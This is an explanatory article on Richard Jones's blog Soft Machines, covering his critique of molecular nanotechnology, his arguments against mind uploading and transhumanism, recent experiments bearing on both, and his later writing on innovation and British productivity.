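# Soft Machines: Richard Jones's blog on nanotechnology, transhumanism and innovation

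## The blog and the nanotechnology dispute it began in

Soft Machines is a blog about nanotechnology, innovation and science policy by Richard A. L. Jones, a British experimental physicist. According to *Blog life*, a short profile in Physics World, Jones started it in August 2004, partly to publicise his book *Soft Machines: Nanotechnology and Life*, which introduces general readers to machinery a few billionths of a metre across. Jones writes in *About Richard Jones* that he studied at Cambridge, became a lecturer there in 1989, moved to Sheffield in 1998 and to Manchester in 2020, and retired in September 2025. He researched polymer molecules at interfaces and in very thin films. That background shows in the blog, because he expects many nanoscale machines to go wrong at their surfaces.

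In its early years, the blog was mainly about nanotechnology. Jones's criticism of transhumanism grew out of that subject and led to a free e-book, *Against Transhumanism*. Later posts are mostly about productivity, British research policy and, more recently, the economics of AI.

Transhumanism is the view that technology can and should carry people beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. The Singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress, usually driven by self-improving machine intelligence, becomes too fast to foresee. Supporters of both ideas counted on nanotechnology to repair bodies cell by cell and to let a superhuman intelligence act on matter. In *The slow road to digital matter*, a post written twenty years after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Jones recalls that Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025.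 Kurzweil also relied on tiny robots to read out the state of a brain for uploading.

### Rigid machines and soft ones

Kurzweil had in mind the nanotechnology of the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). Molecular nanotechnology, or MNT, is Drexler's proposal to build products with rigid, mostly diamond-like machines that place atoms precisely. The machines would have gears, bearings and motors like those in a factory, but so small that a gear would contain a few thousand atoms. They would make things by mechanosynthesis, in which a positioned tool tip pushes a molecule into place to form a chemical bond.

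One such tool would be far too slow. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, estimates that a human cell contains about 10¹⁴ atoms and a pancreas at least 80 billion cells, so one replacement organ would need some 10²⁵ atoms. Drexler first proposed an "assembler" that would build more assemblers until there were enough. Later versions replace it with a "nanofactory" of countless tiny production lines, in which nothing has to copy itself.

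Jones accepted a good deal of this. In December 2004 he set out his position for new readers in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He wrote that machines that work on single molecules are certainly possible, because living cells are full of them, and he credited Drexler with making that argument in 1986. He did not think that *Nanosystems* contained obvious errors or broke physical laws, but he complained that nanoscale science had moved on since the book came out in 1992 and that many of its vital components remained "black boxes". The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted Drexler's ideas, thought a working fabricator was plausible within a decade, which Jones called highly implausible.

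The dispute rests on a disagreement about design. Heat constantly jostles small objects at random, an effect called Brownian motion. At this scale, surface forces that are negligible in a car engine are strong enough to stick parts together, and water behaves like treacle. Cells make use of these conditions. Their molecules bump about until they fall into the right arrangement, and their proteins do work by changing shape. Jones calls artificial devices that work on these principles soft nanotechnology. A rigid machine has to resist the same jostling and stickiness, so Jones considers gears a poor choice for warm, wet environments.

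Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, questioned whether biology's designs are the best available, asking why life had never discovered graphite, a very strong material. Jones replied in the Soft Machines post *If biology is so smart, how come it never invented the mobile* that evolution has had longest to work on its smallest machines, so these should be nearest the optimum, and that small organisms need toughness and self-repair more than raw strength. This is persuasive for a device in the bloodstream but much less so for a factory sealed in a vacuum, since Drexler's supporters could fairly object that no organism has ever had to work in one.

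Jones also disagreed with the best-known critic of MNT, the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that a robot arm could never steer all the atoms in a reaction at once, because its fingers would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. In another Soft Machines post of September 2004, Jones objected that this reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible too. Molecules in a flask react without anyone steering them, following the easiest route from one low-energy state to another, as walkers keep to a valley and cross at the pass. Fixing one reactant to a surface leaves fewer ways to depart from that route. He pointed to an experiment in which a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with an atomically sharp probe, had joined two iodobenzene molecules into one biphenyl. Jones noted that the experimenters worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero and needed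 electrons from the probe as well as pushing.

### Six challenges

With Smalley's objection set aside, the engineering details remained, and the two camps barely discussed them with each other. An exception was the correspondence between Phoenix and Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist with long experience of scanning probes. Robert Freitas, who favoured building diamond structures directly with such probes, had published a scheme for the first steps. Moriarty answered with an eight-page letter asking how the diamond cluster would grow and whether the tool tip would take the pyramid shape that the scheme required. Jones took the letter to mean that the tip very probably would not. He also thought the two sides differed in method. Drexler's followers tended to say that if one approach failed they would try another, whereas Moriarty thought each failure took the field further from a machine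 that could build nearly anything.

A public debate took place in Nottingham on 26 August 2005, and Moriarty was corresponding author for the published record. Jones then tried to turn the quarrel into a research programme with *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The post dates from about Christmas 2005, judging by the year Jones later gave and the first commenters, who wish him a merry Christmas. He described it as what he would write if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology. He would reject the proposal, award $2 million for preliminary studies, and invite the applicants back in two years.

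Designers drew the gears of molecular nanotechnology (MNT) with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has its proper number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Real surfaces often rearrange into a different structure, and a tiny gear is nearly all surface. Some small diamond clusters grow a graphite-like skin. Jones asked for quantum-chemical calculations on actual machine parts, followed by simulations that allow chemical reactions, to see whether a part that is not in its most stable state would last long enough to be useful.

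A commenter called Jim, who thought MNT possible, suggested that engineers might exploit rearrangement. Brian Wang, a supporter of MNT and the most persistent commenter, later cited a 2006 simulation by Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others, in which a tool reliably placed pairs of carbon atoms on diamond at room temperature. The simulation had taken more than 10,000 hours of computing, and when Jones was not satisfied, Wang accused him of moving the goalposts. But Jones had asked about finished parts from the start, and a reliable way of adding two atoms to a flat surface doesn't establish that a gear would keep its shape, either half-built or finished.

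**Thermal noise.** Machinery depends on parts that fit, and at room temperature nanoscale parts constantly flex. An illustration, which is not Jones's own, gives the scale. Treat a part as a spring of stiffness s. The typical size of its wobble is then

x = √(kT / s)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, and one of 0.1 newtons per metre by about 0.2. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond sit about 0.15 nanometres apart. The stiff part therefore stays well within an atom's width and the floppy one does not.

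Drexler had done a calculation of this kind for the tip of a molecular positioner and found an uncertainty smaller than an atom. Jones thought this necessary but perhaps insufficient, and the same formula shows why. A chain of a hundred of the stiff parts, mounted one on another, has a stiffness of only 0.1 newtons per metre, so its far end wobbles by 0.2 nanometres. The existing simulations also pinned the machines to fixed points that no real mounting would provide. Jones wanted simulations of fairly complex machines at realistic temperatures, with the mountings free to shake. Michael Vassar, whose comments another reader passed on, answered that one can always cool the machine. Cooling may be enough for a factory, but a medical robot has to run at body temperature.

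Supporters expected almost no friction between perfectly clean diamond surfaces. Jones agreed that it would be low, but the estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low in the cases where he could compare them with detailed simulations. He preferred to think of friction here as energy leaking from the intended motion into random vibration, which happens whenever bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs. The machines would have enormous internal surfaces and run at high power, so even a small leak could heat them and make the surfaces more likely to rearrange. He asked supporters to apply the recent research on nanoscale friction and to simulate simple moving systems.

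The great power claimed for molecular nanotechnology rested on one electrostatic motor in *Nanosystems*, in effect a Van de Graaff generator run backwards. Parts that touched would stick, so charge would pass between different materials by electron tunnelling across a small gap. Tunnelling current falls roughly tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre added to the gap, so a wobble that would hardly matter elsewhere could disrupt the motor. Drexler had given only an outline, and Jones asked for a design specified atom by atom, with its materials named and tested. Wang proposed lasers as a temporary power source, and Vassar proposed pistons driven from outside. Either might run a machine, but neither supports the performance figures that made the original motor attractive.

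MNT needs an extremely good vacuum inside, because stray water or oxygen molecules would react with exposed surfaces and wreck the mechanism. But it must also take in raw material and let out products. Supporters cited the pumps in cell membranes, but these work because they are flexible, and they make mistakes. Jones asked for a rigid valve that admits one chosen molecule and excludes oxygen and water "with 100% efficiency".

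That demand was too strong, because thermodynamics forbids perfect separation, as Jones himself later told a commenter who suggested existing purification membranes. Jim's version of the test, which requires a valve with a very low but stated error rate, is fairer. Meeting it would still take a design for the valve and some estimate of how many stray molecules a machine can tolerate.

**The path from today's technology.** Freitas wanted to proceed directly with scanning probes. Drexler preferred to begin with soft, biological-style machines and use them to build hard ones. Jones could not picture that transition, because the two kinds of machine work in incompatible environments. He asked Freitas's camp to work with microscopists on real mechanosynthesis and Drexler's to produce a concrete plan. Vassar took Jones to mean that what nobody has done probably cannot be done. That was uncharitable,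 since Jones was asking for experiments, but he later treated the slow progress as evidence against the programme.

Much of the remaining argument in the comments was about money. Wang held that sceptics had deprived the field of money and made it a dangerous career. Jones answered that Moriarty had won about $1.7 million of British public money for a project with "molecular manufacturing" in its title, and that he had supported the bid himself. He added that he had just gone through more than 500 papers in DNA nanotechnology, which builds small structures and devices out of DNA. Researchers there also complained about funding, but had entered the field in large numbers anyway. A commenter called Hal made what seems the soundest argument, that supporters of such a radical technology carry the burden of proof, but that a list of unsolved problems does not show it will fail.

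### The 2008 article and the straw man

Jones took his case to a larger audience in June 2008, with an article in a special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In it he granted that the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, does the job of an assembler under the control of genetic instructions, but he expected no transhumanist transformation from nanotechnology within the next century. The magazine overstated his position by announcing on its contents page that nanoscale robots "violate the laws of physics", as the Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's vision, pointed out in *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* That claim did not appear in the article's own subtitle and contradicted what Jones had written in 2004.

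Freitas and Merkle replied with a list of technical objections, and Jones addressed nine of them in 2009 in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*. They said sealed housings would protect the gears. Jones answered that a microchip can be sealed because only electrical signals cross its boundary, while a medical robot must exchange molecules with the blood. They also cited superlubricity, the near-absence of friction between rigid surfaces whose atoms are out of step. Jones replied that a large block of diamond is stiff but a machine part a few nanometres across is rather floppy, and that he had seen no simulation of friction in such parts. They claimed that most diamond nanocrystals keep their surfaces if suitably coated, but he cited calculations in which particles of 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres rearranged anyway. He conceded that none of this proved such machines impossible.

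One defender of MNT has accused Jones of attacking a straw man, because everyone has known since the 1990s that Drexler's early designs were naive. The charge has some merit where Jones mocks magazine pictures of nanosubmarines, but it fails against his six challenges. Freitas and Merkle credit Jones and Moriarty in their public list of open problems, Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, last modified in September 2024. They ask for a detailed motor, a selective pump, friction studies and simulations with shaking mounts, in places almost in Jones's words. They ask for "nearly 100% efficiency" from the pump, which corrects his slip.

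### Experiments up to 2026

In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones saw little progress on the six challenges. He rejected the explanation that a hostile American establishment had blocked the work, since nothing had stopped China from doing it. Meanwhile, softer approaches had produced results: molecular motors that earned Ben Feringa a share of a Nobel prize in 2016, structures folded from DNA, and the self-assembled particles that carry messenger RNA in Covid vaccines.

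His verdict on the sixth challenge became partly outdated in 2026, when Cowie, Deimert and colleagues carried out the kind of step Freitas had proposed and described it in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, all of them at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. The tool is a small diamond-like cage with three legs, a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a cap. The team first used voltage pulses to strip hydrogen from two chosen sites on a silicon surface, and another pulse to remove the cap. They then switched the voltage off and brought the surface and tool together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the two apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, leaving the carbon pair on the silicon.

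This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team drew an X from nine carbon pairs and added second pairs on top of the first to make four-carbon chains. The carbon travels as part of the tool and leaves it when a particular bond breaks, so the result counts against Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, much as Jones had argued in 2004. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) quotes Damian Allis, a co-author who had worked on the theory for over 22 years, suggesting that the controversy over feasibility may have ended.

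He is right about mechanosynthesis itself, but judging by the yields, a factory is still far off. The four steps that built an eight-carbon pattern succeeded 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so all four would succeed in about 70 per cent of runs if the steps are independent. A gear of 10,000 carbon atoms would need 5,000 placements. Even if each placement succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, fewer than one gear in a hundred would be free of errors unless the machine could find and correct its mistakes.

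*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment that bears on the first challenge. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. With carbon in place of its one germanium atom, the tool removed silicon atoms instead, in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees. The researchers removed about ten atoms in sequence and could sometimes pick up a stray atom left on the surface, a first form of error correction. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the surface spontaneously formed new bonds across the gap, even in the extreme cold, which is the sort of behaviour Jones had warned of. Yet the resulting patterns matched simulations, which gives some support to Jim's hope, in the comments on the six challenges, that designers could learn to plan for it.

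Both teams built on silicon, although the parts in *Nanosystems* are mostly diamond-like. They also worked in ultra-high vacuum and at very low temperatures. By the formula above, cooling from room temperature to 4 degrees above absolute zero cuts thermal wobble about ninefold, so the experiments do little to answer the second challenge. None of the experiments included a sliding part, a motor or a valve.

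## Mind uploading and the case against transhumanism

Jones gathered his criticisms of the wider transhumanist movement in the e-book *Against Transhumanism: the delusion of technological transcendence*, released in January 2016. Version 1.0 is 54 pages long and consists of lightly edited pieces he had already published on the blog and elsewhere. In the title of the post announcing it, Jones charged that transhumanism is technically wrong, is ideologically suspect, and damages the way people talk about technology. Part of his technical criticism concerns nanotechnology, and the rest concerns mind uploading, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer so well that nobody could tell its outputs from the original's.

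### The argument against uploading

Jones argued against mind uploading in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a long post published on Soft Machines in 2014, when the film *Transcendence* had brought the idea to cinemas. He asked whether uploading will be possible for anyone now alive, and whether it is possible at all. He did not appeal to a soul or to undiscovered physics. He even thinks that the brain is a computer, though one so unlike manufactured computers that the comparison misleads people.

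An upload would start from the connectome, the full map of the connections between neurons. Jones estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, 100,000 miles of fibre and at least a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. The thinnest fibres are only hundreds of nanometres across. Electron microscopes can resolve them, but only in thin slices of tissue. Magnetic resonance scanners leave the brain whole, but resolve details only down to about a millimetre. Jones expected someone to map a human brain within decades, but only one from a person who had already died. Kurzweil proposed to avoid this with tiny robots that would read the brain from inside, if anyone could build them.

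The map would also omit the brain's state: its electrical activity, the build-up of ions across its membranes and what its molecules are doing. Researchers can fill the gaps with standard equations for nerve impulses and synapses, as the Blue Brain simulation project did. But those equations contain numbers that differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain learns. Typical values are enough for a model of brains in general, but to model one person, researchers would need that person's values, and no experiment on a living brain can measure them all.

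Jones then takes up a comparison that seems to count against him. Engineers accurately simulate a mobile phone's processor before anyone has made one, although no two chips are alike atom for atom and no computer could follow all the electrons. This is possible because a chip has three levels of description. Electrons and ions give the materials their properties, the materials make up transistors and circuits, and the circuits carry out logical operations. Designers choose transistors with sharp thresholds so that small physical differences do not change a one into a zero. This creates a digital abstraction layer, a designed separation that lets engineers describe a computer's logic without the physics of its parts and makes it fairly easy for one chip to imitate another.

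Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect it to have such a layer. Brain activity also keeps changing the brain's physical structure, strengthening some synapses and making or removing others.

Without that layer, a simulation has to model the level at which the computing happens, which for Jones is the molecule. He draws on a 1995 paper by the biologist Dennis Bray, who pointed out that a protein can act as a logic gate. Small molecules bind to it and switch its chemical activity on or off, and its products can switch other proteins in turn. Networks of such proteins let an amoeba find food without any neurons. Neurons added fast, long-distance electrical signals, but these still depend on proteins that change shape to let ions through a membrane. A faithful simulation would therefore have to record the position, number and state of the relevant molecules, which Jones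 considered far beyond any foreseeable computer.

He gave no figure for the computing power, but a rough calculation, added here as an illustration, shows why he was so confident. A human brain holds about 4 × 10²⁵ water molecules, and simulations of molecular motion typically need about 10¹⁵ steps for each second of real time. Following every water molecule would take

4 × 10²⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10⁴⁰ updates per second.

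An exascale supercomputer performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it falls short by a factor of about 10²², even on the generous assumption that each update takes a single operation. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 150 years. But the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulation needs. If synapses are enough, updating 10¹⁵ of them a thousand times a second takes 10¹⁸ updates per second, which the same machine could just about manage on the same assumption.

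### How much detail is enough?

Jones's post mentions the Langevin equation, which avoids the need to simulate all the water molecules around a protein by replacing them with friction and random kicks. In *Could We Upload A Brain To A Computer* (Jones, 2016), he added that nobody knows how many molecules the brain contains, let alone how many are vital. He also wrote that emulation could work only if someone could separate the brain's logical operations from its messy molecular detail, and his case depends on this condition.

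Jones doubts that the brain has a layer that can be simulated on its own, because brains evolved rather than being designed. This argument is weaker than it looks. Evolution produced the four-letter code of DNA, which is close to digital. Nerve impulses are all-or-nothing events with a threshold, the property that makes chips so easy to simulate, though synapses are much less tidy. Whether the brain has a usable layer has to be tested by experiment and can't be inferred from the fact that it evolved.

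Jones's emphasis on random motion is also a reason to doubt that a simulation of the brain needs molecular detail. If the brain's molecules are in constant Brownian motion, yet a person keeps the same memories and habits, most of that detail can't matter to who the person is. A simulation would need to reproduce the statistics of the motion, but not each collision.

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) describes operations in which surgeons cool a patient to about 10°C and stop the heart for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, yet patients wake up as themselves. Hayworth concludes that memory and personality lie in lasting structure, mostly the pattern of synapses, and that it is unrealistic to demand simulation at molecular resolution. The surgery supports the first conclusion better than the second. It shows that an upload could do without a record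 of ongoing electrical activity, but the cooled brain keeps its proteins as well as its wiring, so the surgery does not show which of them a simulation could omit.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) offers theoretical support for leaving out biological detail. It hypothesizes that, once one knows the brain is a neural network, few further biological details constrain the best algorithm for it to use. That would help someone trying to understand brains in general, but an upload needs one person's memories, and the hypothesis covers how networks operate, not how synapses change during learning.

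It is also possible to copy a system without understanding it. The MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, has about 3,510 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped and simulated every connection. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) recounts that applying the standard analyses of neuroscience to this complete map did not reveal what the chip was computing, which suggests that a connectome would not be enough to explain a mind. But the simulation ran correctly because its makers knew how a transistor behaves. A brain emulation might likewise work without anyone understanding thought, if it had the right rule and the right numbers for every synapse, but Jones doubts that anyone can meet this condition.

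A reader referred Jones to the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had already read it, and thought it acknowledged some of the problems he raised but dismissed them too briefly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the roadmap gives emulation roughly a 50 per cent chance by 2064, and that the date depends heavily on which features of neurons turn out to be essential. Jones, Sandberg and Bostrom agree that this is unknown, but they expect opposite answers.

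### Worms and flies

In 2014 the only complete connectome belonged to the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers have since mapped the fruit fly's brain, which has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the Janelia research campus, Google and partners. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes a simulated primate connectome as a ten-year goal. A human brain has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's, but Jones was right to expect rapid progress in mapping.

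Simulations built on these maps have done better than his molecular premise would suggest. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the fly's wiring, combined with a realistic model of its eye, is enough to perform several visual tasks. The researchers also tested randomised versions of the wiring, and the real connectome came close to the best accuracy possible under biological constraints. At least for these tasks, a simulation can do much of the useful computation without modelling the molecules.

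The most publicised attempt is less informative. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected 139,255 simulated neurons to a simulated fly body, which walked and groomed itself. Each neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total reached a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the fly could not form memories because the model had no rules for changing its synapses. This is a serious gap in anything called an upload, since Jones expected the molecular detail to matter in how synapses change.

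Lifelike walking also doesn't show that a model has captured an animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The resulting creature walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, but they learned nothing about either species from it. Jones's own test for an upload is that nobody can tell its outputs from the original's, and this test would have to cover far more than a few stereotyped movements.

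Attempts to move a function from one network to another are at an earlier stage. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (2026) found that its method could compress neural data but could not transfer function, because the receiving network's wiring interfered. The tests used a 306-neuron connectome and artificial networks of 40 neurons, which are too small to support many conclusions about brains. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They do not cover the preservation of personality.

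Jones concludes that nobody now alive will be uploaded. His conclusion still looks likely, but he overstated its certainty. He begins his post by giving it "a high degree of probability" and ends by saying there is nothing tentative about it. Some children born in 2014 will live into the 2090s, and it is hard to be certain what neuroscience and computing will achieve over eight decades.

### Possible in principle, and for whom?

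Jones also argued, much more tentatively, that uploading may be impossible in principle. Uncharged molecules attract one another through van der Waals forces, which come from fluctuating electromagnetic fields. These fluctuations are partly quantum-mechanical, so he traced the randomness of the brain's molecules to quantum physics. He combined this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's speculation that some quantum unpredictability goes back to the initial state of the universe and that nobody could know or copy it. If both ideas are right, this unpredictability might affect human decisions, and no simulation could reproduce it. Jones did not claim that the brain is a quantum computer, which he thought unlikely because cells are warm and wet.

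Even if the physics holds, the conclusion doesn't follow easily. A simulation could have the same kind of randomness without making the same random choices, and a person who lived through a moment twice might also choose differently. One commenter objected that, at most, uploading would need special hardware. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist writer, argued similarly in Prisco (2016), *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*, that if minds need particular physical properties, engineers will have to build materials with those properties. But he fully agreed that uploading is very unlikely to arrive in time for people now alive.

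In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) asks whether a successful copy would be conscious. He imagines replacing a brain one neuron at a time with devices that respond exactly as the originals did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have extinguished it, which seems incredible. If it faded, someone with badly diminished experience would go on sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that consciousness stays throughout, and that it depends on how a system is organised rather than on what it is made of. He adds that a simulated computer is a real computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

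This argument is compatible with nearly everything in Jones's post, because Chalmers assumes perfect replacements, including for any parts smaller than a neuron that matter. He accepts that this assumption fails if some of the brain's workings are not computable. He is also unsure whether the copy would be the same person. If scientists scanned Dave without harming him, there would be a biological Dave and a digital one, and most people would say the biological one was Dave. It is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into him. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate before trying it.

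Hayworth identifies a person with a lifetime's store of memories and skills, so he readily accepts a copy that has them as the same person. He also accepts that the process would destroy the brain, which Jones treats as an obstacle. In his plan, surgeons pump chemicals through the blood vessels to fix proteins and fats in place, then replace the brain's water with plastic resin. Machines cut the hardened brain into strips and scan them at a resolution of five nanometres. A computer works out the connections and estimates the strength of each synapse. The resin would preserve the brain for thousands of years, so someone alive today could wait in storage until about 2110.

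If that worked, Jones's firm conclusion would be false for anyone preserved soon enough. His remarks on cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, suggest how he would answer. He agreed that brain tissue turned to glass at −192°C would stay unchanged indefinitely. But molecules begin to change at death, and the cooling disturbs them further, so the information may be gone before the tissue is stable. He also wondered why a future society would spend resources reviving these particular people. Hayworth's chemicals fix many proteins in position, which partly answers the first objection, but his plan still relies on estimating each synapse's behaviour from its preserved structure.

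Jones was equally critical of the hope of living long enough to see uploading arrive. He wrote that life expectancy had risen mainly because fewer people died early, while diseases of old age such as Alzheimer's had no effective treatment or firmly understood cause. He called radical life extension "a hollow joke" given how many old people were suffering from dementia.

### An old story about the future

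Jones bases his ideological criticism of transhumanism on its history. In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, written shortly before the uploading post, he observes that believers in the Singularity expect abundance, eternal life and the care of a benevolent superior being, all within their own lifetimes. He traces this hope along two routes.

One route to transhumanism runs through the British scientific left between the world wars. Jones credits the biologist Julian Huxley with the word "transhumanism". In 1929 the Marxist scientist Desmond Bernal imagined that people would improve themselves until humanity dissolved into radiation. Bernal also anticipated something like uploading. Lit Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* quotes his description of a living brain in a short cylinder, supplied by an artificial heart and lungs. The other route is Russian. Nikolai Fyodorov,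 a nineteenth-century mystic, wanted science to gather the scattered atoms of the dead and resurrect them to settle other worlds. He influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who became a prophet of space travel.

Jones traces both to the medieval expectation of an earthly paradise, and especially to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages and thought the last was about to begin. The historian Norman Cohn argued that this scheme led through Hegel and Marx to modern theories of historical inevitability. To these theories Jones adds technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course and determines how society changes.

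Transhumanism's more recent ancestors are well established, and the website Critical Posthumanism also lists Fyodorov and Bernal among the forerunners. The link from Joachim to Kurzweil is looser. Jones hears an echo of Joachim in the title of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but a commenter called Luke dismissed the title as marketing.

Jones admitted that good ideas can have religious origins. His main complaint was that determinism is wrong and harmful, because people who think progress is inevitable have less reason to work for it. David Wood, a transhumanist, replied under the post that determinism is a vocal strand of the movement but not the dominant one. He named Bostrom, Sandberg and Max More among writers who stress possibility and risk, and added that treating a movement as bound by its origins is another kind of inevitabilism. Jones partly agreed, but said that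 he cared most about the version of transhumanism that reaches the wider culture, and that Kurzweil sells far more books than those writers.

That answer narrows the charge to popular transhumanism, where it is strongest. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, accepts the historical claim and even the religious one, but calls the charge of determinism a straw man. He says he and his friends make plans, not predictions. In *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, which introduces a 75-minute interview with Jones, Nikola Danaylov (2016) also rejects the general verdict but agrees with many of the specifics.

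### The economy of promises

Jones drew on Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, to explain why transhumanism matters outside the movement. Soft Machines' *Does transhumanism matter?* sets out Carrico's view that "technology" is really many technologies, which people choose to develop or neglect. Carrico argues that describing technology as one unstoppable force hides those choices and flatters the rich people making them. Jones added that fast progress in computing leads people to assume that medicine and energy are advancing just as quickly. He was more positive than Carrico about progress so far. Carrico answered in Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015) that progress is always toward a particular goal, and that the people who bear its burdens are rarely the ones who benefit most.

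Jones had already found similar habits among his colleagues. *The Economy of Promises* (2008), a Soft Machines essay first published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, opens with an American cancer plan that linked nanotechnology to the goal of "eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015". The plan never quite promised a cure, but a careless reader would have thought it did. University press offices remove the caution from scientific papers, and funders who demand economic impact encourage researchers to exaggerate. A scientist may privately doubt that one project will change the world, but justify claiming it will because science as a whole does. Even ethicists contribute, since debating the consequences of a remote technology makes it seem closer. The Foresight Institute thought the overall point was good.

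In the uploading post, Jones applied this to neuroscience. Researchers who simulate brains can benefit when famous people promise immortality, even if they don't promise it themselves, and he feared that money would go to simulation instead of experiments on the causes of dementia. A reader with four neurological disorders wrote that it felt unfair for people without his problems to dismiss such hopes. Jones replied that distant dreams should not divert effort from work that could help people like the reader within their lifetimes.

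Prisco objected that transhumanists "influence" priorities rather than distort them, as citizens of a democracy may, and that a few scouts cost little. The small number of people working on emulation suggests he is right about its direct cost. Jones worried about the larger field around it but gave no figures showing that talk of uploading had moved any money there. Large promises about simulated brains continue to attract projects. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and noted remaining questions about whether it would be feasible or useful.

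## Productivity and innovation policy

Most of Jones's later posts are about the work people must do if progress is not inevitable. He set out the general argument in *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, which began as a lecture at University College London in 2014. There he argued that different technologies advance at different speeds. He was answering both Kurzweil's followers, who thought that innovation was accelerating, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who blamed slow growth in rich countries on a slowdown in technology.

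Digital innovation is fairly easy. A few engineers with cheap hardware can build a global business, and by one account all of Twitter once ran on a laptop. Developing new materials and energy sources takes a lot of money over many years. Biology is harder still, because organisms are complex and adapt to what is done to them, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics. The cost of developing a new drug doubled about every nine years for six decades, despite great advances in basic biology.

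Jones's main example is the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Developing it to industrial scale cost about $100 million at 1919 prices. The German government paid about half, mainly because it wanted explosives. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimates that more than half the world's population would starve without the process. But it runs on fossil fuels. Jones concludes that societies can't simply stop innovating, because they depend on technologies that they will have to replace.

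The lecture was a contribution to "responsible innovation", a movement to steer research towards goals that the public shares. Reason's *The Luddites' Veto* attacks the movement as a threat to progress and points out that some of its supporters have argued for "responsible stagnation". Jones disagrees. He found the most powerful criticism in the work of followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who hold that nobody can know in advance which inventions people will want, and that only markets can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Jones accepted that markets are good at gathering this knowledge, but they give more weight to the wishes of the rich. He also thought them better at steady improvement than at large leaps, many of which had come from state programmes or protected monopolies such as Bell Labs. The Hayekian criticism still has some force, since states also back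 projects that come to nothing. In *Anglofuturism and the Shock of the Old*, Jones mentions the satellite launcher that Britain developed after the war and then abandoned.

### The British slowdown

Labour productivity is economic output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment or better skills, and economists call the growth that neither explains total factor productivity, or TFP:

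growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + contribution of skills + growth in TFP

Here α is capital's share of national income. If α is a third and skills stay the same, then 3 per cent growth in capital per hour and 2 per cent growth in output per hour mean that TFP has grown by 1 per cent. Economists often treat TFP as a measure of technology, but Martin (2025) points out in *The UK Productivity Slowdown* that it also includes every error in the other figures.

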